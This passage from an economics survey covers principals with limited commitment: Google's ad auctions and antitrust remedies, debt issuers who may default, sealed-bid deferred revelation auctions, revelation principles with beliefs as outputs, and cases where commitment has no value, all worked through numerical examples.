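The finding concerns undisclosed changes to the formula, not invented rival bids, but the two look the same to an advertiser. If his price goes up, he can attribute it to stronger competition, and he has no way to check whether that is true.

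In April 2025 another federal court ruled that Google's business of placing ads on other companies' websites was an illegal monopoly. Google denied the government's allegations in both cases and said it would appeal. It said publishers choose its tools because they are "simple, affordable and effective" (NewsNation, *Google's digital ad network declared an illegal monopoly*).

The remedies leave Google in charge of the auctions. In September 2026 the government lost its bid to make Google sell its ad exchange, and Google does not have to open the code of its auction logic to outsiders either (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). Open code would have let anyone inspect the rules, though not the bids Google applied them to. Google must instead relax some of its rules and appoint an antitrust monitor (Hale, 2026, *Google's ad tech monopoly will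 remain, but must relax rules*). Whether the monitor makes the auctions more credible will depend on what the monitor can see.

### Promises that the principal may break openly

Some principals can break a contract openly. When a borrower fails to repay a loan, the lender sees the breach, but the law limits the consequences for the borrower. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies a principal who knows how tempted she will be to break the contract, but the agent does not.

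In Li's main example, the principal issues debt at an interest rate r, and an investor chooses an amount i to invest. The investment costs him i + i²/2 and is worth 2i to the principal. She owes him i + ri. If she does not pay, a court gives him her endowment θ.

| | Issuer's gain | Investor's gain |
|---|---|---|
| She repays | i − ri | ri − i²/2 |
| She defaults | 2i − θ | θ − i − i²/2 |

An investor who expects repayment gains most by choosing i = r. The issuer then gains r − r², which is largest at r = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The debt at that point is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, so she will repay only if her endowment is at least 3/4. With a smaller one, the highest rate she can credibly offer is the one at which the debt equals the endowment:

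r(1 + r) = θ.

If θ is 5/16, this gives r = 1/4, and she gains 1/4 − 1/16 = 0.1875 instead of 0.25.

| Endowment | Rate | Issuer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 or more | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Promising more makes things worse. If the issuer with 5/16 offers 1/2, the investor knows that she will default on any debt above 5/16, so he invests only 0.208, which keeps the debt at exactly 5/16. She gains 0.104.

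### When the endowment is private

Suppose the issuer's endowment is either 5/16 or 1, and only she knows which. If the investor took an offer of 1/2 to mean that her endowment was 1, he would invest 1/2. An issuer with 5/16 would then make the same offer, default, and gain 1 − 5/16 = 0.6875. The issuer with the larger endowment therefore cannot distinguish herself by making the offer she would make if her endowment were public.

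In some equilibria, the issuer still does better than a weak issuer would on her own. Suppose 95 per cent of issuers are strong and all issuers, strong and weak, offer 1/2. The strong ones repay and the weak ones default. The investor expects this and chooses i = 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.425. A strong issuer gains 0.2125 and a weak one 0.5375. Both gain more than the 0.1875 they would get by offering 1/4, and the investor is better off too. Nobody switches to another rate, because the investor would assume that any unexpected offer came from a weak issuer.

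Li rules out this equilibrium with the Intuitive Criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987. If the principal makes an unexpected offer, the agent must assign zero probability to every type of principal who would lose by making that offer whatever the agent believed, provided that some other type might gain.

If an issuer offers 0.4, the investor will invest at most 0.4, whatever he believes about her. A weak issuer would default and gain at most 0.8 − 0.3125 = 0.4875, which is less than the 0.5375 she already has. A strong issuer would gain 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 if the investor trusted her, which is more than her current 0.2125. By the criterion, the investor must therefore conclude that the offer came from a strong issuer, so he invests 0.4. Strong issuers then abandon the rate of 1/2, and the equilibrium fails.

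The same reasoning removes every equilibrium in which some issuers repay and others default on the same terms. The issuers who repay care about the interest rate, while those who default care only about how much the investor puts in. There is always a lower rate at which even a trusting investor would invest slightly less than before. An issuer who would default loses by offering that rate, but one who would repay saves more in interest than she loses from the reduced investment. Li proved that in any equilibrium that survives, every type earns what the weakest type would earn if she were known to be the weakest. In the example, all issuers offer 1/4 and gain 0.1875, whatever the share of weak issuers, as long as it is above zero.

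A version of the result also holds when default destroys value, for example when a government agency refuses to pay a supplier and incurs a penalty that nobody receives. Li's proof for this case covers only equilibria in which the agent does not randomise.

Marina Halac (2012), Jin Li and Niko Matouschek (2013 and 2023), and Matthias Fahn and Nicolas Klein (2019) also studied principals with private information and limited commitment, and found that the information does affect the contract. In their models the relationship is repeated, so a principal keeps her word to preserve its future value. They also select the equilibrium that is best for the principal, or one that cannot be improved for everyone. Li suggests that one of these two differences explains the disagreement. The choice of equilibrium is enough to reverse the result in the example above, because the equilibrium that the criterion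 eliminates is better for everyone than the one that survives. Li's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that investors reason in the way Cho and Kreps describe.

If they do, information about issuers helps only when it rules out the weakest ones. Suppose a rating agency certifies that an issuer's endowment is at least 0.56. The issuer can then offer 0.4 and gain 0.24, even if her endowment is 0.7. Li found that when each extra grade is costly, a rating system that sorts issuers into ordered bands is optimal, and each issuer borrows on the terms that suit the weakest issuer in her band.

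### Sealed bids that the auctioneer cannot open

Auctioneers can also use cryptography to bind themselves to the rules. A cryptographic commitment lets a sender fix a number that nobody else can read and reveal it later without being able to change it. The deferred revelation auction uses these commitments in two rounds. First, each bidder sends a commitment to a bid, along with a deposit, and everyone sees the full list of commitments. Then the bidders reveal their bids, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever is higher. Anyone who doesn't reveal their bid loses the deposit.

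The auctioneer can no longer invent a bid of 9.9 after she has seen the 10. She can still plant locked bids under false names and open only the useful ones, which is why the deposit matters. Suppose there is one real bidder, with a value uniform on [0,1], and the reserve is 1/2. She plants a fake bid of 0.75. If the real bid is higher, which happens a quarter of the time, she opens the fake and collects 0.75 instead of 0.5. If the real bid is between 0.5 and 0.75, she leaves the fake locked, sells at 0.5 and loses the deposit d. If the real bid is below 0.5, there is no sale to lose, and she can open the fake at no cost. Her expected gain is

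¼ × 0.25 − ¼d,

which is zero when d is 0.25. For a fake bid of f, it is (f − ½)(1 − f − d), so a deposit of 0.5 makes every single fake unprofitable. The auction then has the dominant strategies of a second-price auction and needs only two rounds, compared with the many rounds of an ascending auction. It escapes the trilemma because bidders act twice and can all see the same list.

The list must be public, because otherwise the auctioneer could show different bidders different lists. A blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can alter, is one way to publish it. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), Chitra and colleagues showed that any public broadcast channel is enough. Akbarpour and Li found something similar without cryptography. When groups of bidders can share information after an auction, the auctioneer has fewer ways to deviate undetected,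 so every mechanism that was credible before remains credible.

Ganesh and Zhang proved that the auction keeps its properties for sales with a structure called a matroid, such as several identical items with at most one per bidder, if very high values are rare enough. The auction is not credible for sales without this structure, such as one where one bidder wants a pair of items and two others each want a different one of the pair.

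A locked bid also does not prove that the bidder is a real person or make the seller hand over the goods. Li's issuer would gain nothing by publishing her contract on a ledger if investors still could not tell what she owns. She would have to prove the size of her endowment or place more of it where a court could reach it.

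## Revelation principles for principals with limited commitment

A principal who can commit to her current terms but not to later ones cannot use the revelation principle as it stands, because a truthful report gives her information that she will act on. Economists have found two ways to save part of the principle. One keeps the type reports but lets the agent misreport some of the time. The other has the agent report to a device, so that he can be truthful without the principal seeing his report.

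### A buyer who sometimes passes as a low type

The cottage owner's buyer values each of two summers at 3 with probability 0.8 and at 1 otherwise. She earned 3.4 whether he revealed his type or revealed nothing, but would earn 4.8 with full commitment. She can get closer to 4.8 if he reveals his type most of the time.

Suppose she asks for 3 in the first summer, and a high type accepts with probability 7/8. Out of 100 buyers, 80 are high types, of whom 70 rent and 10 refuse. The 20 low types also refuse, so 10 of the 30 refusals come from high types, and her belief that a buyer who refused is a high type is 1/3. At that belief, a price of 3 in the second summer earns her 1 on average and a price of 1 earns her 1 for certain, so charging 3 is a best reply. A high type who expects a price of 3 in both summers gains nothing whether he rents or refuses, so he is willing to accept with probability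 7/8.

Of the hundred buyers, seventy pay 3 in both summers, ten high types pay 3 only in the second, and twenty never rent. The seller earns 450, or 4.5 per buyer, which is 0.3 less than if the ten high types had also paid 3 in the first summer.

This equilibrium assumes she charges 3 when she is indifferent, but the assumption matters little. If high types refuse slightly more often, her belief that she faces a high type after a refusal rises above 1/3, so she strictly prefers 3 and earns only a little less than 4.5.

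The arrangement is also a direct mechanism. The seller asks the buyer his type, rents to him at 3 if he says "high", and keeps the cottage empty if he says "low". Reporting truthfully is a best reply for both types, but the high type does so only with probability 7/8. If he always reported truthfully, a report of "low" would prove that his type is low, and the seller would then cut the price to 1.

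### Why as many messages as types are enough

In 2001, Bester and Strausz proved a revelation principle for a principal with limited commitment who faces one agent with finitely many types. It applies to equilibria on the efficient frontier, meaning that no other equilibrium gives the principal more while leaving every type of agent with the same payoff. For any such equilibrium of any mechanism, some direct mechanism has an equilibrium with the same payoffs. In that equilibrium, reporting truthfully is a best reply for every type, but the agent may sometimes lie.

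The cottage shows why extra messages add nothing on the frontier. Suppose the buyer can accept at 3, say "no", or say "perhaps next year", and gets no cottage after either of the last two answers. Let the buyers use these messages in such a way that the seller's belief is 1 after an acceptance, 0.6 after "perhaps" and 1/3 after "no", and let the three answers come with probabilities 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. These beliefs average 0.8, the prior, as Bayes' rule always requires. She charges 3 in the second summer in every case and earns

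0.6 × 6 + 0.25 × 1.8 + 0.15 × 1 = 4.2.

Every type is indifferent among the messages he uses, so the modeller can move buyers from one message to another without giving anyone a reason to object. If each message keeps the same mix of types, the seller's belief after it stays the same, and so does her price. Two of the three beliefs are enough to average 0.8:

- With probability 0.7 on acceptance and 0.3 on "no", nobody says "perhaps", and she earns 4.5.
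- With probability 0.5 on acceptance and 0.5 on "perhaps", nobody says "no", and she earns 3.9.

The original equilibrium lies halfway between these two. Since one of the shifts raises her payoff, that equilibrium was not on the frontier. In an equilibrium on the frontier, neither shift can raise her payoff, so neither can lower it, and she can drop a message without being worse off. With n types, the same argument reduces any larger number of messages to n.

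The argument needs finitely many types and covers only the frontier. Doval and Skreta add that the many-period version is implicitly limited to equilibria in which play depends only on the current state. It therefore leaves out equilibria like Ausubel and Deneckere's, in which customers' expectations punish a seller for departing from her price path.

### Several agents

The result fails with more than one agent. *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle* (Bester and Strausz 2000) gives a counterexample with two agents, only one of whom has private information. His type is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The principal chooses a number y and wants it to be 0 for type 1 and 2 for type 2. The informed agent wants 0.5 for type 1 and 1.5 for type 2, and the other agent always wants 1. The principal and the informed agent each lose the square of the distance between y and the number they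 want, and the other agent loses ten times the square.

The principal's best choice is twice her probability that the agent is type 2. Suppose the informed agent can say "1", "2" or "no comment", and each type reports truthfully half the time and says "no comment" otherwise. The principal then chooses 0 after "1", 2 after "2" and 1 after "no comment". Type 1's preferred choice is equally far from 0 and 1, and type 2's is equally far from 1 and 2, so both types are willing to mix.

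| | Principal | Informed agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| He always reveals his type | 0 | −0.25 | −10 |
| He reveals nothing | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Three messages, each type mixing | −0.5 | −0.25 | −5 |

Only the first two rows are possible with two messages, and each is worse than the third row for either the principal or the second agent. The argument used to remove "perhaps" fails here, because moving the informed agent between messages helps either the principal or the second agent and hurts the other.

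Payments between the parties remove the problem in this example. Evans and Reiche (2007), in a paper also called *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, point out that the total payoff is higher when the informed agent reveals nothing. The second agent could pay the principal 1 in advance for a mechanism with two messages in which the informed agent reveals nothing, and both would be better off than with three messages. They proved that direct mechanisms suffice whenever the parties can make such payments and only one agent has private information. In effect, the principal and the uninformed agent act as a single party maximising their total payoff.

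They also showed that payments are not enough when two agents have private information. In their example, the principal tries to match her action to both agents' types. If she were sure of the first agent's type, the second agent would want to pass for the same type whatever his own type was. He is honest only because she sometimes takes a cautious action that depends on his type alone, and she takes it only when she is unsure of the first agent's type. So the first agent must sometimes leave her unsure. With a third message, he can reveal his type half the time and reveal nothing otherwise, and the players' payoffs add up to 13/8. If each agent has only two messages, every equilibrium gives a lower total.

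### A device that keeps the report from the principal

The high-type renter misreports one time in eight so that the seller stays unsure of his type. A communication device could randomize for him. In Bester and Strausz (2003), *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2007, the principal's contract includes such a device. The agent sends it a private report, and it publishes a message chosen at random with probabilities fixed in the contract. The principal sees only the message.

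With such a device, the modeller can again assume that the agent reports truthfully. The proof is the clerk's argument from the original revelation principle, with the device as the clerk. The device draws each message with the same probability with which the reported type would have sent it. The principal sees the same messages as before, from the same mix of types, so she holds the same beliefs and has the same best replies.

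For the cottage, the device publishes the seller's new belief that the buyer is a high type.

| Report | Published belief | Probability | First summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 1 | 7/8 | rents at 3 |
| "High" | 1/3 | 1/8 | stays away |
| "Low" | 1/3 | 1 | stays away |

Only high types can produce the belief 1, so it is correct. By Bayes' rule, the other belief is correct too:

(0.8 × 1/8) / (0.8 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.1/0.3 = 1/3.

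The seller charges 3 in the second summer at either belief. A high type gains nothing whatever he reports, so he is willing to report truthfully. A low type who claims to be high would, with probability 7/8, pay 3 for a stay worth 1, an average loss of 1.75. The seller earns 6 with probability 0.7 and an average of 1 with probability 0.3, so expected earnings are again 4.5.

In this example the device only replaces the buyer's own randomising, but in others it lets the principal earn more. Bester and Strausz consider an employer who can fix a worker's wage by contract but chooses his speed of work, y, afterwards. The worker is equally likely to be able or less able. Working at speed y costs an able worker y²/6 and a less able one y²/5. It is worth 10y − y²/4 to the employer if the worker is able and 10y − y² if he is less able. She would choose a speed of 20 if she were sure he was able and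 5 if she were sure he was less able.

If the worker's message goes straight to the principal, her best contract pays 5 to a worker who says he is less able and 20 to one who says he is able. Half of the less able workers claim to be able, so she sets a speed of 10 for everyone who makes that claim, and she earns 27.5 on average. When a less able worker reports honestly, the best device announces him as less able about 80 per cent of the time and as able otherwise. It always announces an able worker as able.

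| Announcement | Wage | Speed | Less able worker's gain | Able worker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less able | 6.02 | 5 | 1.02 | 1.86 |
| Able | 31.20 | 13.27 | −4.01 | 1.86 |

The employer now earns 28.70. A less able worker who chose his own announcement would never choose "able", because he would lose 4.01. An agent who mixes must be indifferent between all the outcomes he sometimes chooses. If a device picks the announcement, he only has to accept the lottery attached to his report, and here his expected payoff from it is zero. The contract must therefore prevent him from quitting after an unfavourable announcement.

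Noise also makes such problems easier to solve. When messages go straight to the principal, any incentive constraint may bind, so the modeller has to try every combination of binding constraints. Bester and Strausz showed that two checks are enough when a device adds noise to the messages, under the usual assumption that types can be ordered by how much they mind a given change in the terms. The modeller checks that no type wants to claim to be the one just below him, and that outcomes rise with type. With ten types, this reduces the number of constraints from 100 to 19. The device also needs at most one message per type, plus one for each place where the requirement that outcomes rise binds.

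### Beliefs as outputs

Bester and Strausz studied a principal who makes one more decision after receiving the agent's message. Repeated dealings add a difficulty, because the agent may base his report on earlier reports that the principal never saw. Doval and Skreta (2022) dealt with this and found that a single set of mechanism outputs, the beliefs the principal might hold about the agent's type, works for every such problem with one agent.

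In what Doval and Skreta call a canonical mechanism, the agent privately reports his type. The mechanism then publishes a belief about his type, drawn with probabilities that depend on the report, and sets the current period's outcome based on that belief alone. Their theorem covers a principal who can offer any mechanism with private reports and public outputs in each of finitely or infinitely many periods. For every equilibrium of that game, on the frontier or off it, there is an equilibrium with the same outcomes that uses only canonical mechanisms. In it, the agent always takes part and tells the truth, and the principal holds whatever belief the mechanism publishes. Doval and Skreta also extended the theorem to a continuum of types.

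The modeller can leave out strategies in which the agent's behaviour depends on his past reports. These reports affect nobody's payoff and the principal cannot see them, so an agent who acts differently because of them must be indifferent between those actions. The modeller can therefore replace the agent's strategy with one that depends only on his type and on public information, chosen so that the principal sees the same distribution of outcomes.

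Today's outcome depends on the belief alone because the principal sees the outcome as well as the belief. If the mechanism published the belief 1/3 and then let only high types into the cottage, she would know from seeing it occupied that the buyer was a high type, and her belief would no longer be 1/3. So the more closely she fits today's terms to the agent's type, the more she learns about him. With full commitment this does not matter, because she can promise to ignore what she learns.

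Two messages can lead to the same belief but different prices. At a belief of 1/3, the cottage owner is indifferent between charging 3 and 1, so a mechanism could use one message to mean "charge 3" and another to mean "charge 1". Beliefs alone can't make this distinction, so Doval and Skreta let both sides watch a public random draw in each period, like a coin toss, which can settle which price follows. The draw doesn't need to depend on the buyer's type, because the belief already contains everything that either message revealed about it.

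### The four constraints

With this theorem, finding the principal's best equilibrium is again a maximisation problem. For the cottage, the mechanism for the first summer must satisfy four conditions.

- **Participation.** Each type gains at least as much as by staying away. The seller can take a refusal to take part as a sign of a high type and charge 3 the next summer, so staying away is worth nothing.
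- **Truth-telling.** No type gains by making the other's report, given that he will still decide for himself whether to rent in the second summer.
- **Bayes' rule.** The published beliefs average to the prior of 0.8, and each is correct given who reports what.
- **Sequential rationality.** The second price is the seller's best reply to the published belief, so it is 3 if the belief is above 1/3 and 1 if it is below. At exactly 1/3 the modeller may choose whichever price suits the seller's plan.

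The first two conditions have the same effect as with full commitment, so the seller can again earn at most 2.4H − 1.4L, where H and L are the average numbers of summers that high and low types stay. Since 80 per cent of buyers are high types, each summer a high type stays is worth 3 to the seller, and each summer a low type stays is worth −7.

At a published belief μ, a summer in which both types stay is worth 3μ − 7(1 − μ) = 10μ − 7, and a summer in which only high types stay is worth 3μ. In the first summer the seller can treat the types differently only by publishing different beliefs, so she rents out the cottage when 10μ − 7 is positive and leaves it empty otherwise. In the second summer she plays her best reply.

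| Published belief | First summer | Second price | Worth to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | 1 | −7 |
| 1/3 | empty | 3 | 1 |
| 0.7 | either | 3 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | rented | 3 | 3.4 |
| 1 | rented | 3 | 6 |

The principal now only has to choose beliefs that average 0.8. She still earns 3.4 if she publishes nothing new or reveals everything. She earns 4.5 if she publishes a belief of 1 with probability 0.7 and a belief of 1/3 with probability 0.3.

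The seller cannot do better. A belief μ is worth at most 7.5μ − 1.5 to her, with equality at 1/3 and at 1. Whatever beliefs she publishes, their average is 0.8, so she earns at most 7.5 × 0.8 − 1.5 = 4.5. This calculation does not involve the buyer's strategies, whereas in the first solution the buyer had to mix in exactly the right proportion.

### Why the outputs are beliefs and not instructions

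In Myerson's extension of the revelation principle to hidden actions, a mediator recommends an action to each agent. Doval and Skreta compare the principal's future self to one of those agents, because today's contract cannot fix her later choices. It would therefore be natural for the mechanism to recommend what she should do tomorrow.

But tomorrow the principal will offer another mechanism. Today's recommendation would have to describe that mechanism, including its outputs, which are themselves recommendations about the mechanism for the day after. If the relationship has a last period, the modeller can start there, where no recommendation about the future is needed, and work backwards. Without a last period, the modeller has no starting point, and the set of possible outputs is defined in terms of itself.

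The principal's belief assigns a probability to each of the agent's types, so it can be described without referring to any mechanism. With two types, a single number is enough. The belief is also what the principal needs to know about the agent to choose her next mechanism. Doval and Skreta showed that with finitely many types, she needs only finitely many beliefs.

### Selling a durable good by rationing

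The wider class of mechanisms changes a result about durable goods. Skreta proved in 2006 that a seller who deals with one buyer over finitely many periods, and can commit only to the current period's terms, does best by posting a price in each period. That proof assumed that the seller sees the buyer's message. Doval and Skreta studied a two-period version with mechanisms that can hide the message from the seller. They proved that posted prices are no longer an equilibrium outcome if the buyer's lowest possible value is zero and the players are patient enough, because the seller would gain by switching to a mechanism that includes rationing.

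The two-period example from the discussion of the Coase conjecture, with values uniform on [0,1] and a discount factor of 0.8, illustrates this. With posted prices, the seller charged 0.45 in the first period and 0.375 in the second, and earned 0.225. Suppose instead that in the first period a customer can either buy for certain at 0.4525 or apply for a one-in-four chance to buy at 0.37. The seller sees who gets the good but not who applied and missed out.

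Customers with values above 0.8 buy for certain, those between 0.37 and 0.8 apply, and the rest wait. The customers left over are everyone below 0.37 and three quarters of those between 0.37 and 0.8. The best price for this group is 0.4, which earns 0.12 in the second period, just above the 0.1199 she could get by charging about 0.35. Her total profit is

0.2 × 0.4525 + 0.43 × ¼ × 0.37 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.2263.

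She earns about half a per cent more this way than with posted prices, which recovers a twentieth of what she loses by being unable to commit. The lottery lets her sell immediately to some customers with middling valuations while leaving enough of them unserved to keep her later price up.

The lottery works only because the seller cannot identify the applicants. If she could, she would ask 0.4 from those who had missed out and about 0.185 from those who had never applied, and customers with middling values would skip the lottery to get the lower price. A mechanism in which she sees the messages also requires every customer to be indifferent between the outcomes he sometimes gets. Here a customer with value 0.6 is not indifferent, because he gains 0.23 if he wins the lottery and only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if he has to wait.

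Rationing does not help the seller in every setting. Doval and Skreta (2020), in *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, studied a seller with no deadline whose buyer has one of two possible values. Posted prices, which change as the seller learns from each refusal, earn her as much as any other mechanism, and rationing earns her the same. They solved the problem by treating the seller as a series of players, one for each belief she might hold, each best-replying to the others' plans. For a continuum of values and more than two periods, the comparison with the older class of mechanisms is unclear, because a seller with more mechanisms to choose from also has more ways to depart from her plan.

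### Who operates the device

All these results assume that the principal cannot read the report. If the buyer trusted the device and the cottage owner secretly read his report, then after a published belief of 1/3 she could charge 3 to the high types and 1 to the low ones, raising her average profit from 4.5 to 4.7. A low type offered a price of 1 could not prove that she had looked, because 1 is also a best reply to the belief 1/3. A high type who suspected her would report "low", and the mechanism would no longer work.

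The device therefore requires the kind of commitment that dishonest auctioneers lack. The usual reply is that a mediator can run it. Bester and Strausz interpret their own device this way, with a mediator who asks the agent for his type and then advises the principal. But a mediator, like Hurwicz's guards, may take bribes, and the cottage owner would gain by paying any bribe of less than 0.2 per buyer.

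The principal sometimes doesn't need a trusted device. The buyer earns the full 4.5 by randomising herself, whereas in the employer example a trusted device is worth 1.2. A shop can also ration without asking anyone to keep a secret, by putting too few units on the shelf and keeping no waiting list. Vincenzo Denicolò and Paolo Garella proposed selling this way in 1999, with a seller who sees only whether the good has sold.

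Beliefs can also be useful outputs when a mediator is not trying to earn money for a principal. *Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication* (2024) studies a mediator who carries information from an informed sender to a receiver and can make the sender destroy some of his own money. Because the receiver cannot commit to his action, the ordinary revelation principle does not apply, but a version with beliefs as outputs does. The receiver learns nothing from the amount of money burned beyond what he learns from the published belief.

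### Private outputs and more agents

Doval and Skreta require the outputs to be public. If only the principal saw them, she would have private information, and the agent would try to infer it from the mechanism she offered next. Whether private outputs would allow different outcomes is an open question.

The informed-principal problem is hard to avoid with several agents. *Informed-Principal Problem in Mechanisms with Limited Commitment* (Kwon, 2019) studies agents whose types are related to each other and persist over time, such as banks exposed to the same shocks. Each agent reports privately and sees only the public outcomes, so from the second period on the principal knows more than any of them about the state of the whole group. A new offer from her may reveal what the others have reported. Kwon proved a revelation principle for this setting and found conditions under which a principal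 who can commit to only one period at a time does as well as one with full commitment.

In *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration*, Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) apply these ideas to auctions in which the seller keeps working with the winner. A drug company that buys the rights to a compound, for instance, still needs technical help from the firm that discovered it. The seller can commit to the auction rules and to how she and the winner will share the proceeds, but not to how hard she will work afterwards.

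In one of their cases, the project's value is the sum of the winner's type and the seller's effort, multiplied by the winner's effort, and an effort of e costs e²/2. If the winner and the seller share the value equally, the seller's best effort is half the effort she expects from the winner. She puts in 1/3 if she thinks his type is 1 and 2/3 if she thinks it is 2. Each bidder therefore cares what she believes about him, and the auction has to determine her belief as well as the winner and the price.

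Wang and colleagues suppose that a trustworthy mediator runs the auction, takes the bidders' reports and publishes a signal about the winner. The best signal reveals the winner's type completely, so the seller gains nothing by adding noise. In practice, an ascending auction can replace the mediator. It gives the same result when the winner's effort is the essential one, if the winner's share and cash payment depend on his bid and on the price at which his last rival dropped out. When the seller's effort is the essential one, it can only come close, because the best mechanism would take the whole value of the project from the weakest winners.

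## When commitment is worth nothing

The cottage owner earns at most 4.5 if she can commit only to the current summer and at most 4.8 if she can commit fully, so full commitment is worth 0.3 to her. In some problems full commitment is worth nothing, because a principal who reacts freely to everything she learns does as well as one who has committed. Most known cases involve agents who can prove part of what they know.

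### Measuring the value of commitment

As before, v(α, σ) is the principal's payoff when she uses the mechanism α and the agent uses the strategy σ. Write BR(α) for the agent's best replies to α. If she commits to α and he breaks ties in her favour, she gets

V(α) = the largest v(α, σ) among the σ in BR(α).

Her best payoff with commitment, V\*, is the largest value that V(α) can take. Commitment has no value if some pair α\*, σ\* gives her V\* and satisfies

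σ\* ∈ BR(α\*) and v(α\*, σ\*) ≥ v(α, σ\*) for every α.

Because of the inequality, she would choose α\* even if nothing bound her.

Comparing outcomes with and without commitment makes sense only for a given game. In their survey *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) fix the protocol, meaning who sends messages and in what order before the principal chooses an outcome. With commitment, she chooses her strategy in this game first, and the agent responds to it. Without commitment, they play the same game, but she does not choose her strategy first.

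The oldest case of zero value is the zero-sum game, in which the principal loses whatever the agent gains. The agent's best reply to α is then the worst reply for her, so by committing she gets the largest payoff she can guarantee. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that, when both players have finitely many pure strategies and may randomise,

max over α of min over σ of v(α, σ) = min over σ of max over α of v(α, σ).

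The right-hand side is the lowest payoff the agent could hold the principal to if he had to commit first. Since the two sides are equal, the strategies that achieve them are best replies to each other, so she gets V\* without committing.

In a variant of the customs officer example, the coast road has side tracks, so the officer catches the smuggler only half the time when they both choose it. If they both choose the mountain road, she always catches him. When she watches the mountain road with probability p, she catches him there with probability p and on the coast with probability (1 − p)/2. He takes the safer road, so she does best to make the two roads equally risky, with p = 1/3, and she catches him a third of the time. If she cannot commit, there is an equilibrium in which each of them chooses the mountain road with probability 1/3, and she still catches him a third of the time.

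At p = 1/3 the smuggler is indifferent between the roads. The officer is also indifferent to which road he takes, because her payoff is the reverse of his. Most of the results in this section depend on this kind of shared indifference.

### A job offer that needs commitment

*A Principal-Agent Relationship with No Advantage to Commitment* (Vohra, Espinosa and Ray, 2021) gives an example in which the coincidence does not occur. An employer can offer an applicant a specialist job, a generalist job or no job. The applicant is a specialist or a generalist with equal probability, and only he knows which. The table lists the employer's payoff first.

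| | Specialist job | Generalist job | No job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant is a specialist | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Applicant is a generalist | −1, 1 | −1/2, 2 | 0, 0 |

She would like to hire only specialists. But if she turned away everyone who admitted to being a generalist, generalists would claim to be specialists. If she can commit but not randomise, she does best to give each applicant the job that suits him. Generalists then have no reason to lie, and she earns ½ × 2 − ½ × ½ = 0.75.

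Without commitment she cannot keep to this. Once an applicant admits he is a generalist, she prefers not to hire him. Whatever she believes about an applicant, the generalist job earns or loses her half as much as the specialist job, so it is never her only best choice. In the only equilibrium outcome, applicants reveal nothing, she offers everyone the specialist job, and she earns ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5.

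If the employer can also commit to a lottery, she can do better than 0.75. She gives the specialist job to anyone who claims to be a specialist, and tosses a coin between the generalist job and no job for anyone who says he is a generalist. A generalist expects ½ × 2 = 1 if he tells the truth and gets 1 from the specialist job if he lies, so he is willing to be honest. Her expected payoff is 1 − ½ × ¼ = 0.875. The generalist is indifferent between honesty and lying, but the employer loses 1/4 on average if he is honest and 1 if he lies.

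The monopolist's menu from the discussion of the revelation principle has the same feature. The high type is indifferent between buying quality 3 for 8 and quality 1/2 for 1/2, but the monopolist earns 3.5 from the first sale and 0.375 from the second.

### Agents who can prove things

Evidence is a message that only some types can send. In the survey's example, someone who can play the piano may perform a sonata or bang on the keys, while someone who cannot play can only bang on the keys. The sonata proves that the player is a pianist, but no performance proves that he is not one.

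Evidence matters most when every type wants the same thing. All applicants want to be hired and all litigants want to win, so if they could claim anything without evidence, they would all say whatever worked best, and the principal would learn nothing. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that evidence does not by itself make commitment unnecessary. It leads economists to study problems, such as this one, that would be trivial without it.

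The revelation principle holds under a condition economists call normality, which is that each type can show all his evidence at once. The principal can then consider only mechanisms in which the agent reports his type truthfully and shows all his evidence before she chooses the outcome. The clerk's argument still works, because the agent can give the clerk every document that the old strategy might have required. Asking for everything does the principal no harm, and it rules out as many impostors as possible. A type needs a reason not to imitate another only if he could produce all of that type's evidence. If someone claims a type without showing all of its evidence, the principal knows that he is deviating, and the mechanism must include an outcome bad enough to deter him.

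Without normality, the principal may have to ask for evidence at random. Suppose some pianists play only classical music, some only blues and some both, and there is time for one piece. A bandleader wants to pay 1 to those who play both. She asks each pianist what he can play. If he says "both", she tosses a coin to choose the style, pays him 1 if he plays it and fines him 10 if he cannot. A classical pianist who says "both" expects ½ × 1 − ½ × 10 = −4.5, so only those who play both will say so. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein first noticed in 2004 that random requests can do this.

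### The first results

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004, 2006) studied a principal who must accept or reject a request from an agent who always wants her to accept. They did not assume normality, and they proved that some equilibrium without commitment gives the principal as much as her optimal mechanism.

Suppose, for example, that a regulator is deciding which of 100 applicants to license. Sixty are fit to hold a licence and 40 are not. Twenty of the unfit applicants have a court judgment against them, which they can show or withhold, and no other applicant has any evidence. The regulator gains 1 from licensing a fit applicant and loses 1 from licensing an unfit one.

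Suppose she commits to license those who show nothing with probability x and those who show a judgment with probability y. The 20 applicants with judgments do whatever gives them the better chance, so per applicant she earns

0.6x − 0.2x − 0.2 × (the larger of x and y),

which is at most 0.2. She reaches 0.2 by licensing everyone. In the direct version of this mechanism, the 20 applicants hand over their judgments and she licenses them anyway. She seems to need commitment for this, since she would rather refuse a person who has just shown her that he is unfit.

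But the applicants are just as happy to withhold the judgments. If they do, she learns nothing when an applicant doesn't show one, so she licenses him because 60 in 100 are fit. She refuses anyone who produces a judgment, so nobody produces one. This is an equilibrium, and she earns 0.2 again.

Unfit applicants will identify themselves only if doing so gives them a better chance of a licence, and the licensing official wants to identify them so that she can refuse them. Commitment would let her promise them that better chance, but information obtained this way is worthless to her.

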